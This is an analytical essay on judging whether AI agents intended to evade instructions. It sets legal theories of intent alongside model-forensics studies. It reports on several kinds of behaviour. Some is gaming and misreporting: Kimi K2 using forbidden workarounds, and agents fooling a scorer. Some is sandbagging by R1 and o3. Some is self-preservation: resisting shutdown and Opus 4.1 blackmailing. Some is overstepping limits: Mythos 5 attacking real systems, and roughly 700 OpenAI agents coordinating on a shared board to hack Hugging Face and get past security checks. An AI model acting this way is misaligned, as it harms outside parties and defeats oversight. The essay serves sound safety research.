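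Neither change shows whether the agent misread the rule or got round it. The extended instruction can show this, but only if the agent keeps delegating without passing it on, because the agent can no longer have misread it. If delegation drops to 20 percent, the result is ambiguous, since an agent that was exploiting a gap in the wording might stop once the retailer closed it, just as one that had misread theTEXT might. The investigator could then show the original instruction to fresh copies of the model that have no report to finish, and ask whether it covers subagents. If 95 out of 100 answer yes, misreading becomes much less likely, although a model might read the instruction differently when it has a deadline to meet.

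An agent can also have two reasons for delegating, each sufficient on its own. Suppose it delegates in 80 percent of runs when delegating saves effort, gets round the instruction, or does both, and in 20 percent otherwise. If an investigator removed only the instruction, the rate would stay at 80 percent, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the instruction had no influence. The rate would also stay at 80 percent if the investigator only gave the agent the tool, so that delegating no longer saved effort. Making both changes would lower it to 20 percent. A "one of the main purposes" test would still cover this agent, as it would a company whose business and tax reasons for a loan were each sufficient.

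Even a clear result shows only how the model tends to behave, while the dispute is about a single run. If the agent delegates in 80 of 100 runs with the instruction and 20 of 100 without it, the instruction caused about 60 of the 80 delegations, assuming it never discourages delegation. The chance that it caused the delegation in the original run is therefore about 75 percent. That would meet the civil standard of proof on this point but not the criminal one, and the agent may still have misread the instruction. Small samples provide much weaker evidence. If the agent delegates in four of five runs with the instruction and two of five without it, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

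### Intending the deletion and intending to evade

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adapts criminal law's definitions of intent to software. Under its definition, an agent directly intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe or infer the result, can foresee that its action might cause the result, and aims to bring it about. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.

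The aim can be implicit, which requires only that the agent had another option it expected to be less likely to cause the result. In the database case, the agent could have passed the instruction on to the subagent. If it foresaw that this would make deletion less likely, it directly intended the deletion under this definition, even if it was only saving effort. The definition is very broad, since by the same reasoning someone who drives instead of taking the train aims at every crash he can foresee. Ashton defends the clause as reflecting what courts do when they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts, but accepts that it needs care.

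Criminal law also treats a result as intended when a person brings it about only as a means. An English court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. Similarly, if the agent's plan depended on deleting the duplicates, it intended the deletion even though its only goal was a working report.

Oblique intent covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain if its plan succeeds. The standard example is someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money and knows that the passengers will die. If the agent knew that deleting the duplicates would also wipe some customers' order histories, it would have obliquely intended that loss.

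The subagent's ignorance does not help the agent much under these principles. A person who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime is guilty just as if he had used a tool. Courts also sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and Ashton notes that American agencies have used this rule against company officers who delegated work to avoid blame. An agent that told its subagent not to report how it fixed the problem would look much like those officers.

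All of this concerns whether the agent intended the *deletion*. An agent that had lost track of the instruction could intend the deletion without meaning to evade the instruction. To prove evasion, one has to show why the agent used the subagent.

The legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition comes closer. Under it, a person acts with an intention if he wants an outcome, believes that his act might bring it about, and acts *because* of that belief. Ashton and Franklin use this definition in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) and argue that it does not require planning, since people act intentionally out of habit. If they are right, the absence of a plan from the agent's chain of thought would not show that the agent lacked intent.

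*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also defines intention by reasons. An agent intends to cause the outcomes that give it reasons to choose its policy, which is its rule for what to do in each situation. The definition builds on one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner and corrects a flaw in it. In the paper's example, an algorithm does best if its user falls asleep but cannot influence whether this happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, what the algorithm intends depends on luck, because it intends the user to watch only in cases where the user falls asleep.

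In the database case, the outcome to examine is that the records are gone and the agent has not touched them itself. An agent that only wanted to save effort would not care whether it had touched them. If the agent used the subagent partly to avoid touching the records, the instruction affected its choice, and the remaining question is whether it had misread the instruction.

These accounts disagree about side effects. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach, the bomber does not intend the passengers' deaths, because he would plant the bomb even if they could somehow survive. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) proposes an addition that would count the deaths as intended. The lost order histories would be intended only on Ashton's wider view. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's narrower view is more useful for evasion, because an agent that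 delegates to save time may be almost certain that it is also sidestepping an instruction. Counting every known side effect as intended would erase the difference between knowledge and purpose that the FedEx and Backpage prosecutions illustrated.

### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure evidence of intention from behaviour alone. They compare the chance of an outcome under the agent's actual way of acting with the lowest and highest chances it could have produced:

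intention quotient = (actual chance − lowest chance) ÷ (highest chance − lowest chance)

A quotient of 0 means that the agent did as much as it could to avoid the outcome, and 1 means that it did as much as it could to cause it. The denominator is the agent's "scope of agency", or how much its choices could change the outcome. In the case study, a quotient of at least 0.75 is evidence of intentional behaviour, and one of 0.25 or less is evidence against it. Both conclusions require a scope of agency of at least 0.5.

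Suppose the agent had these options, again with invented numbers:

| What the agent does | Chance that the records are deleted |
|---|---|
| writes the report around the duplicates itself | 2% |
| starts a subagent and passes on the instruction | 10% |
| starts a subagent without the instruction | 80% |
| tells a subagent to delete the records | 98% |

The agent chose the 80 percent option, so the quotient is (0.80 − 0.02) ÷ (0.98 − 0.02), or about 0.81. The denominator, 0.96, is the scope of agency. This result is evidence that the agent intended the deletion. If it had passed the instruction on to the subagent, the quotient would have been about 0.08.

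Now suppose a nightly clean-up program would probably have deleted the duplicates anyway. The lowest chance of deletion the agent could choose is then 85 percent, the highest is still 98 percent, and its actual choice gives 95 percent. The quotient is 0.77, but the scope of agency is only 0.13, so the method supports no conclusion.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied a simulated car that hit a pedestrian. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18 because the road was slippery and a parked truck blocked the view, leaving the driving program little chance to change the outcome. They then added 20 scenarios that varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. The average quotient rose to 0.84 and the average scope of agency to about 0.50, which they counted as evidence that the program was trying to hit the pedestrian. A second driving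 program's quotient stayed near 0.53, between the two thresholds, even after 100 scenarios.

The agent's 0.81 doesn't help distinguish the three explanations, because it would be the same under each. The formula includes the chance of deletion but not the agent's reason for choosing the subagent. It also relies on the investigator's estimates. If the agent thought its subagent would almost certainly leave the records alone, the 80 percent figure is weak evidence of what the agent intended.

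Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), claims only to find evidence of intention, because an agent acting at random could behave the same way. An agent can also intend a result and still score below 1, for instance because it is balancing several goals or was imperfectly trained.

The method treats everyone except the agent as part of the environment. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave open how to handle a group that causes a result no member intended. The database case could easily be an example, because the subagent deleted the records without knowing about the instruction, and the agent, which knew about it, deleted nothing.

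### Does the law need the agent's intent?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so the retailer would have to sue the software firm. Suppose their contract sets a higher penalty for deliberately circumventing the retailer's instructions. Legal scholars disagree about whether the agent's reasons should matter to a claim for that penalty.

Bathaee (2018) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that the usual tests fail when nobody understands how an AI system works. Courts can cross-examine people and read their emails, but such a system cannot explain its decisions. The firm's intent may be no easier to prove, because its staff may not have foreseen what the system would do. Bathaee would keep the existing tests to some extent where AI only assists a human decision. Where it acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent the system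 is, what limits people put on it and how closely they watched it. The retailer would therefore need the agent's permission settings and proof of whether anyone at the firm was monitoring its subagents.

The agent's message to its subagent, and its chain of thought if the firm kept it, could take the place of the emails that Bathaee thought would be missing. But these texts may not show what caused the agent to delegate, and his objection still applies to the extent that they don't.

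Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would rely less on intent. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, quote their view that AI programs are like agents that have no intentions but create risks for people. A court taking this approach would judge the humans responsible by an objective standard, usually reasonableness. The retailer would need evidence that the firm could have foreseen a subagent working without the instruction, and that a reasonable firm would have prevented it. The firm could have made the database read-only, for example, or automatically copied every restriction to every subagent. The court would not have to choose among the three explanations.

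This works well for ordinary damages, but it doesn't settle whether the firm owes the higher penalty. The same difficulty arises under some other laws, such as those against spoofing, which means placing market orders with the intent to cancel them and mislead other traders. If a trading program cannot have an intention and no human intended the particular orders, it is hard to say that anyone has committed the offence.

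Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies behind it. They argue that the law already treats conduct as intentional without looking for a mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller said he had signed as a joke, because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds of their own. The approach resembles the Australian one, in which courts look for the purpose an observer would infer.

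Their experiments test whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal through repeated failures and whether they devise negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Comparable evidence in the database case would be a log showing that the agent tried to delete the records itself, received a refusal that cited the instruction, and then started the subagent. That sequence would be harder to explain as saving effort. A legal fiction can also attribute a deliberate purpose to a firm whose agent only misread the instruction, so a court would still have good reason to look at the reruns.

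In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) examine an AI system's design to find the humans at fault. They use proxies: how strongly the system pursues goals for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. They then map which people or systems influenced which others. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates subagents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was too general to make him liable, and nobody can sue the agents.

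Applying this to the database would require the firm's design documents, its tests of earlier versions and a record of every message between the agents. How hard an agent pursues its goal is a poor proxy for evasion, since it may work just as hard to finish a report under any of the three explanations. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a more detailed measure, which scores a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence. They have not yet validated it, and even a reliable score would describe the system in general, not its reason for one delegation.

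The design evidence is more useful against the firm itself. If its engineers had seen earlier agents drop instructions when delegating, and released the product anyway, the retailer could argue that the firm was reckless. If the engineers had left subagents unrestricted so that the firm could promise customers an obedient agent and still get the forbidden work done, the firm would have intended to evade, whatever the agent's reasons were. The retailer could look for evidence of that intent in the engineers' emails.

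## Rerunning the scene: investigations of Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and o3

Researchers have run tests like those in the database example on real models. This work, which they call model forensics or sometimes model incrimination, investigates why a model did something troubling. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post that argues for the field, gives the example of a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. A filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough if the model was only trying to speed up the system, but a model trying to escape monitoring would look for a way round the filter.

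The researchers call a bad action a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent. Misalignment in this sense requires less than evasive purpose does, because knowledge is enough. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule to save effort is misaligned even if it never looked for a way round the rule.

The 2026 paper *Model Incrimination* presents six simulated jobs in which models do something troubling. For each job, the researchers first read the model's chain of thought for possible explanations, then test what each explanation predicts by changing part of the job and running the model again. Since nobody knows the true reason for the behavior in advance, they rely on several independent experiments supporting the same explanation.

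Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, in *Why did my model do that*, describe four jobs of this kind:

- The model improves an email to investors and finds a file showing that the company's main customer uses its product to monitor an ethnic minority.
- It takes a maths test and finds a note from an earlier copy of itself, which made the questions too easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. It then has to say whether it noticed anything suspicious.
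- It has to work out a secret number from unreliable hints, but it could also open the file that contains the number.
- It takes a maths test and finds a document saying that its developers will remove its mathematical abilities if it scores too well.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

In another small task, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic check for type errors to a software library. Type errors are places where code uses the wrong kind of data, such as text instead of a number. Kimi also had to add a marker file and commit it, meaning save it to the project's permanent record. The library already contained a great many type errors, which blocked the commit. Kimi could fix them all or use a workaround, but its instructions prohibited workarounds. It used one in 13 percent of runs.

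Kimi K2's chain of thought suggested why it used the workaround. It often wrote remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and sometimes claimed that its own approach was more proper than the user's. If it was avoiding effort, it should use the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly.

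An honest worker might behave the same way, though. Someone who asks for a small job may not want hundreds of unrelated repairs, and Kimi could have reasoned that the user had not foreseen them. The researchers therefore described the situation to Kimi in the third person and asked what should be done. If Kimi had misunderstood the job, it should have answered at least some of the time that the errors should stay, but it never did.

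This is good evidence that Kimi could read the instructions correctly, but weaker evidence that it did so while it was working. In the secret number job, it defended opening the file as legitimate 80 percent of the time when asked at the end of its own run, but never when it judged the run as an outsider. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found a similar gap in a later model, Kimi K3, which never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 83 of 120 coding runs.

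The effort test would also prove less about the agent in the database example. If there were four duplicate records instead of 400, the agent could easily write the report around them and would no longer need them removed. It would then delegate less often whether it had been trying to save effort or to evade the retailer's instruction.

The researchers next tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove of the workaround. If it did, it might try to hide what it had done. They let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. They expected a model with something to hide to choose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after fixing all the errors, but they never found this difference. The honest runs let them count how often Kimi chose the narrow review when it had nothing to hide, whereas courts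 have no such count for the badges of fraud.

The researchers concluded that the workarounds showed "real laziness, but no substantial evidence of misalignment", but said they could easily be wrong. Concealment would have been strong evidence against Kimi K2 Thinking, but its absence does little to clear the model. Kimi may have recognised the review as a test, or not understood which choice would expose it. It may also have known that it was disobeying but been unwilling to cover it up. Kimi K3's behaviour makes this last possibility more plausible. In 70 of its 83 cheating runs, it openly explained that one of the tests it had to pass conflicted with the task, and asked the team to correct that test. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, cheated in all 120 runs and never explained the conflict.

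### Two models that underperformed

The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 both took the version of the maths test that included a threat. According to a document they found, if they scored above 50 percent, the developers would remove their knowledge of arithmetic instead of deploying them. Both models sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An obvious explanation is that they wanted to keep their abilities or be deployed.

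Singh and Kroiz first reversed the threat, so that a score below 50 percent would have the bad consequence. R1 then scored below 50 percent in only 5 of 432 runs, which showed that it was able to do the maths. Its chain of thought suggested an innocent reason for its low scores under the original threat, which was that R1 often took the document as an instruction to do badly.

To test this, they added a sentence saying that they wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs, or 35 percent. It often acknowledged the new sentence and then reasoned its way past it. They then tried two more thorough changes:

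- They deleted a sentence saying that they wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, marked the threat as a note for developers only, and made the document longer.
- They moved the threat into a record of deleted text, with an explanation that it still applied but that the model was not supposed to see it.

Sandbagging largely disappeared, falling to about 6 percent. The same changes worked on o3. Singh and Kroiz wrote that confusion about the user's wishes "fully explained" the behaviour of both models.

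A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected in the discussion below the post. That study varied the consequence of a high score. o3 underperformed when the consequence affected its deployment or abilities, but not when the consequence was unrelated to either. A model that was merely confused by the document should have been confused in both cases.

One of the post's lead authors replied that the instructions in the earlier study had also mentioned deployment. A threat not to deploy the model conflicted with those instructions in a way that other threats did not, so confusion could still explain the difference. The critic then produced results from versions that did not mention deployment, each run 200 times. In many of them, o3 still underperformed when its deployment or abilities were at stake, but not when the consequence was unrelated. The author accepted that this answered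 his objection.

He also conceded that the post's conclusion about o3 was too strong. Confusion was consistent with o3's behaviour in their own version of the test, but this was "far from conclusive". They had not investigated o3 as carefully as R1, could not read its full chain of thought, and should either have discussed the earlier results or left o3 out. He remained confident about R1. The critic had claimed only that avoiding these consequences explained at least *some* of o3's sandbagging.

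They still disagreed about what it proves when an edit makes bad behaviour disappear. The critic thought that some combination of edits will almost always do this. The author answered that he had not searched for one. He had designed the edits to remove R1's confusion and then applied them unchanged to o3. That is a good answer to a charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't rule out that o3 wanted to keep its abilities and acted on this only when it could persuade itself that the user would approve. Making the user's wishes clear would stop such a model, just as it would stop an honestly confused one. The longer document may also have made the threat less prominent, which could reduce sandbagging under either explanation.

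### Resistance to shutdown and blackmail

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which a closer look supported a more innocent explanation. The researchers chose them to make that point, so the list does not show how often troubling behaviour turns out to be innocent.

In one case, models solving maths problems disabled their shutdown mechanism despite being told to allow shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the models were told that shutdown had priority, they stopped resisting. A model trying to preserve itself should have kept resisting, so this is fairly strong evidence against self-preservation in that setting. It does not entirely excuse the original behaviour, because the models had already been told to allow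 the shutdown.

The blackmail case is less clear. Researchers had tested whether models would blackmail someone, given the chance, after learning that a company planned to delete them. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, resorted to blackmail in 86 percent of runs. Its prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18 percent.

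The instruction therefore explains most of the blackmail, but not the remaining 18 percent. It might also have activated a motive that the model already had. Macar and colleagues found evidence against that motive, since sentences about self-preservation in the chain of thought had almost no effect on whether models blackmailed anyone. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in these tests, so the figures for Opus 4.1 should not be applied to its newer models.

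### What reruns can add to the evidence in a courtroom

Unlike the court in BlackRock, an investigator can often check what would have happened without a suspected motive, and can test several possible motives separately.

The investor email is the most detailed example. Kimi K2.5 added a warning about the surveillance in 65 percent of runs. When Singh and Kroiz replaced the troubling file with a harmless one, Kimi never added the warning. Removing only the ethical problem lowered the rate to 35 percent, about three times the effect of any other single change. Removing several concerns together lowered it to about 3 percent. The rate also varied widely with the recipient, from 88 percent in emails to the company's board to 11 percent in emails to landlords, although the surveillance was the same.

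These results also helped check Kimi's own explanation. When it had to justify its changes to the email, Kimi mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law more often than ethics, although removing the ethical problem had the largest effect. A court that suspects a director of giving a respectable reason instead of the real one has to look for contradictions in documents and other testimony.

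### Rerunning a real incident

Laboratory jobs are easy to repeat because the researchers built them. To repeat a real incident, an investigator needs at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even these may not be enough if the model used outside services that have since changed.

Anthropic faced this problem when it investigated a security exercise involving its model Claude Mythos 5. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In July 2026 Anthropic said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation because it relied too heavily on what the model had said it believed.

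Anthropic had restarted Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to the plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead with the plan in about 45 percent of runs, the same as before. If it had gone ahead mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often.

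But the belief made some difference. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Anthropic described the model as reckless, a term that also fits a person who goes ahead knowing that he may well be harming someone and stops only when he is certain.

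The reruns were imperfect copies of the incident. Another model had to imitate the replies of outside systems, and the restarted model could see its own earlier misconduct in the transcript, which may have encouraged it to continue. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. An investigator who tested the reminder in only one position could have reached the wrong conclusion about whether the model gave weight to its instructions.

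Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than reruns, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. Singh and Kroiz consider careful changes to the situation by far their best way to check an explanation. Some of this disagreement may be due to the length of the runs. Singh and Kroiz could restart a short job from the beginning, while the runs in Anthropic's incidents had lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

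### When a rerun misleads

A model may behave differently if it thinks someone is testing it. Kimi K2.5 wrote that the investor email might be a test in fewer than 10 percent of runs, and it behaved almost identically in those runs and the others. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse as well as better. Researchers have found Gemini models that worked out which bad action a test was designed to detect and then deliberately took it.

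Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident cannot show whether two newer models would have stopped on the real internet. They took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5, but before doing so they always correctly wrote that the environment was simulated.

It is also hard to change only one thing. When Singh and Kroiz presented the secret number task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, Kimi K2 Thinking's cheating fell from 77 to 57 percent. But the casual version also led the model to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encouraged cheating, so the drop probably understates the effect of the assessment's seriousness.

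One motive can also mask the effect of another, as in the database example. In the investor email, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered Kimi K2.5's warning rate only from 65 to 59 percent. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19 to 3 percent.

More fundamentally, a model may not have a stable motive to find. R1 concealed the tampering with the maths test in 47 percent of runs when an earlier copy of itself had done it, but in only 7 percent when a whistleblowing employee had. Singh and Kroiz concluded that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier self. But R1 also concealed the tampering much less often when they deleted one sentence from the note, where the earlier copy said it hoped R1 would understand. In the secret number job, the first few paragraphs of Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning could largely determine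 whether it cheated, before it had tried anything. Restarting the model after those paragraphs would therefore make the effect of a chance beginning look like a settled intention.

*AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful behaviour by AI agents, found that no two of the models it covered were vulnerable in the same way. This is another reason not to infer o3's motives from R1's.

The researchers deal with unstable motives by defining "motivation" as any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. This makes motives testable, but it can fail to explain why a model acted as it did on a particular occasion. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model that had broken into outside systems eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking the company. When Anthropic restarted the model at that point and let it take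 up to ten more actions, it stopped attacking in only 5.5 percent of reruns.

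## The Hugging Face attack: motive in the agents' messages and reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had nothing to do with the agents' assigned work. Investigators could not rerun the model behind most of the attack, so they had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents had written, much as a court infers motive from emails and memos.

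OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without the internet. But an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave each other messages on a shared server, which they used as a message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs.

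The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness, so they thought the flags were useless on their own. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Some agents hoped to find clues about the scorer on Hugging Face, and about 700 of them eventually joined the attack on its servers. An internal research model ran about 95 percent of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, ran the rest.

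### What OpenAI handed over

Two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The report describes a record that few litigants could expect to have: more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought.

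This investigation is the nearest thing yet to legal discovery against AI agents, and, as often happens in discovery, the first search for records was too narrow. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 15 messages about the attack and could find the author of only three of them in that set. OpenAI then ran a larger check, which put the set's coverage at roughly 30 percent, and invited the investigators back. This time it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators could now attribute 99 out of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection. Litigants who suspect that the other side has searched its files too narrowly can seldom run the same check, because they rarely have a complete set of messages to sample from.

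Unlike in discovery, no court had ordered OpenAI to cooperate. OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 into the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase or leave out the rest. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained the research model.

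Wijk and colleagues say that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but an opposing party in a lawsuit would not have had to consider future invitations.

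According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had said a month earlier that a full inquiry into an agent's motives would require, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search their training data for similar behaviour. METR got most of the transcripts and interviews, but it could not run the main model or search its training data.

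OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, against 91 for the outside investigation. A critical post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words. OpenAI's accompanying blog post quotes some short fragments, but the outside report is a much better source on motive.

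### How the investigators inferred motive

About 100 agents joined the attack in the busiest hour, between 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read these agents' transcripts and tag every reason each one expressed for joining.

| Reason expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| finding solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
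| obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, so the average agent had between three and four reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol then chose a primary motive for each agent, which was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or other agents' runs for about 30 percent. These two motives can be hard to separate, because an agent might want to read another agent's run to see how the scorer had treated it. How the analyst sorted those cases would matter a lot under a rule that required a dominant purpose, but hardly at all under a "one of the main purposes" rule.

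In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions as a primary driver of the attack, but accepts that many kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the scorer mattered more. Their reading fits the agents' situation better, because most already had a correct flag and many were sure that no legitimate solution existed, so an answer key would have been of limited use to them.

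OpenAI's technical report calls the models' actions a byproduct of their attempts to solve the tests. That description is generous, because the agents had concluded that their tests were impossible and were still trying to get a passing score.

The table is weaker evidence than 97 out of 100 suggests. The message board had been mainly about fooling the scorer since 9 July, so an agent that stayed out of the attack would probably have expressed an interest in the scorer too. The investigators did not tag a comparison group of agents that stayed out, and one would have been hard to find, because more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined. The agents' interest in the scorer explains what they hoped to gain from Hugging Face, but not why they joined when they did. They may have joined because one agent had found a way to read files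 on Hugging Face's servers and others had copied it, since participation jumped after that.

Only a quarter of the agents cited an assignment. There is little evidence to support a defence that the rest were following orders, although OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some settings, and they may have treated another agent's request as an instruction without saying so.

### What the agents knew

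Under the test's instructions, only the specified weakness counted. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked very hard to get round it. They looked for ways to make a flag obtained by cheating look legitimate. They therefore wanted a result that the rule denied them, and many said so in their reasoning. This is stronger evidence of an evasive purpose than anything HMRC had in JTI Acquisition.

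The agents also knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The investigators checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the job. Misreading the task is therefore a poor explanation for the behavior of the agents in those samples. However, the samples were small compared with the 700 attackers, and they came from the earlier, less complete collection.

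A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and a third vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating a real person. The third agent had also found working Hugging Face passwords and the first way into the company's servers. It could evidently recognise and respect a limit, which makes it harder to believe that it simply failed to notice the limits it crossed.

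Courts also look for concealment. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and some attached innocent descriptions to malicious files. They seldom wrote about hiding from people. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. Their reasons included that reporting wasn't their task and that they saw no way to do it.

### Why one agent gave work to so many others

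The clearest case of delegation concerns an agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name). It arrived about ten hours after the board began, with the same impossible task as the board's founder but much more computing left to use. The founder passed its notes to PHASEONE[big], which then sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that started with PHASEONE[big].

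Workload explains much of this delegation. PHASEONE[big] reasoned that it should build a way to delegate instead of handling everything itself, and it complained that agents were duplicating each other's work. One of its early assignments divides a job into parts, suggesting some for the other agent and listing those it will do itself. The parts it kept were as forbidden as the parts it gave away, which is good evidence that it was coordinating work in the ordinary way, not delegating to avoid doing anything forbidden itself.

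Other assignments were made because many of the board's experiments could wreck the run of the agent that carried them out, and a few produced information only after that agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. PHASEONE[big] appointed long-running agents as recruiters, who looked for volunteers with little budget left. The recruiters also approached agents that the board called "poisoned", meaning they had seen their flag by cheating and expected the scorer to detect it.

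One such volunteer, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that a poisoned agent had no score to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but that fairness to the others was a reason to go ahead. It appears to have run the experiment, though the investigators could not confirm this.

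PHASEONE[big] was also poisoned, so by the recruiter's argument it too had no score to lose. But it had a large budget and many projects under way, all of which would have ended with its run, and that is probably why it found others to take the risk. An investigator could call this self-interest or good management, and the published extracts aren't enough to tell which it was. Either way, it used other agents to protect its run, and the same rules applied to those volunteers.

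That is also the main reason we can learn little from the incident about delegation as a way round a prohibition. In the database example, the retailer's instruction bound the agent and did not mention subagents. The agents in the attack all worked under the same rules, so passing a forbidden job to another agent did not make it any more permissible. Some did look for gaps in the rules that agents on the board had made for themselves. One found passwords for a cloud service, noted that nobody on the board had put a hold on using them, and took this to mean it was free to see what they opened. But it planned to use them itself rather than pass the job to another agent.

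Agents came closest to evasive delegation when they tried to avoid being poisoned. They sometimes warned a newcomer not to look at the flag for the newcomer's own task, so that its transcript would stay clean while others did the tainted research. This is similar to a company keeping one director ignorant so that he can sign an honest-looking declaration. But the agents' purpose was to deceive the scorer, and no published extract shows an agent handing over a step *because* its own transcript must not contain it.

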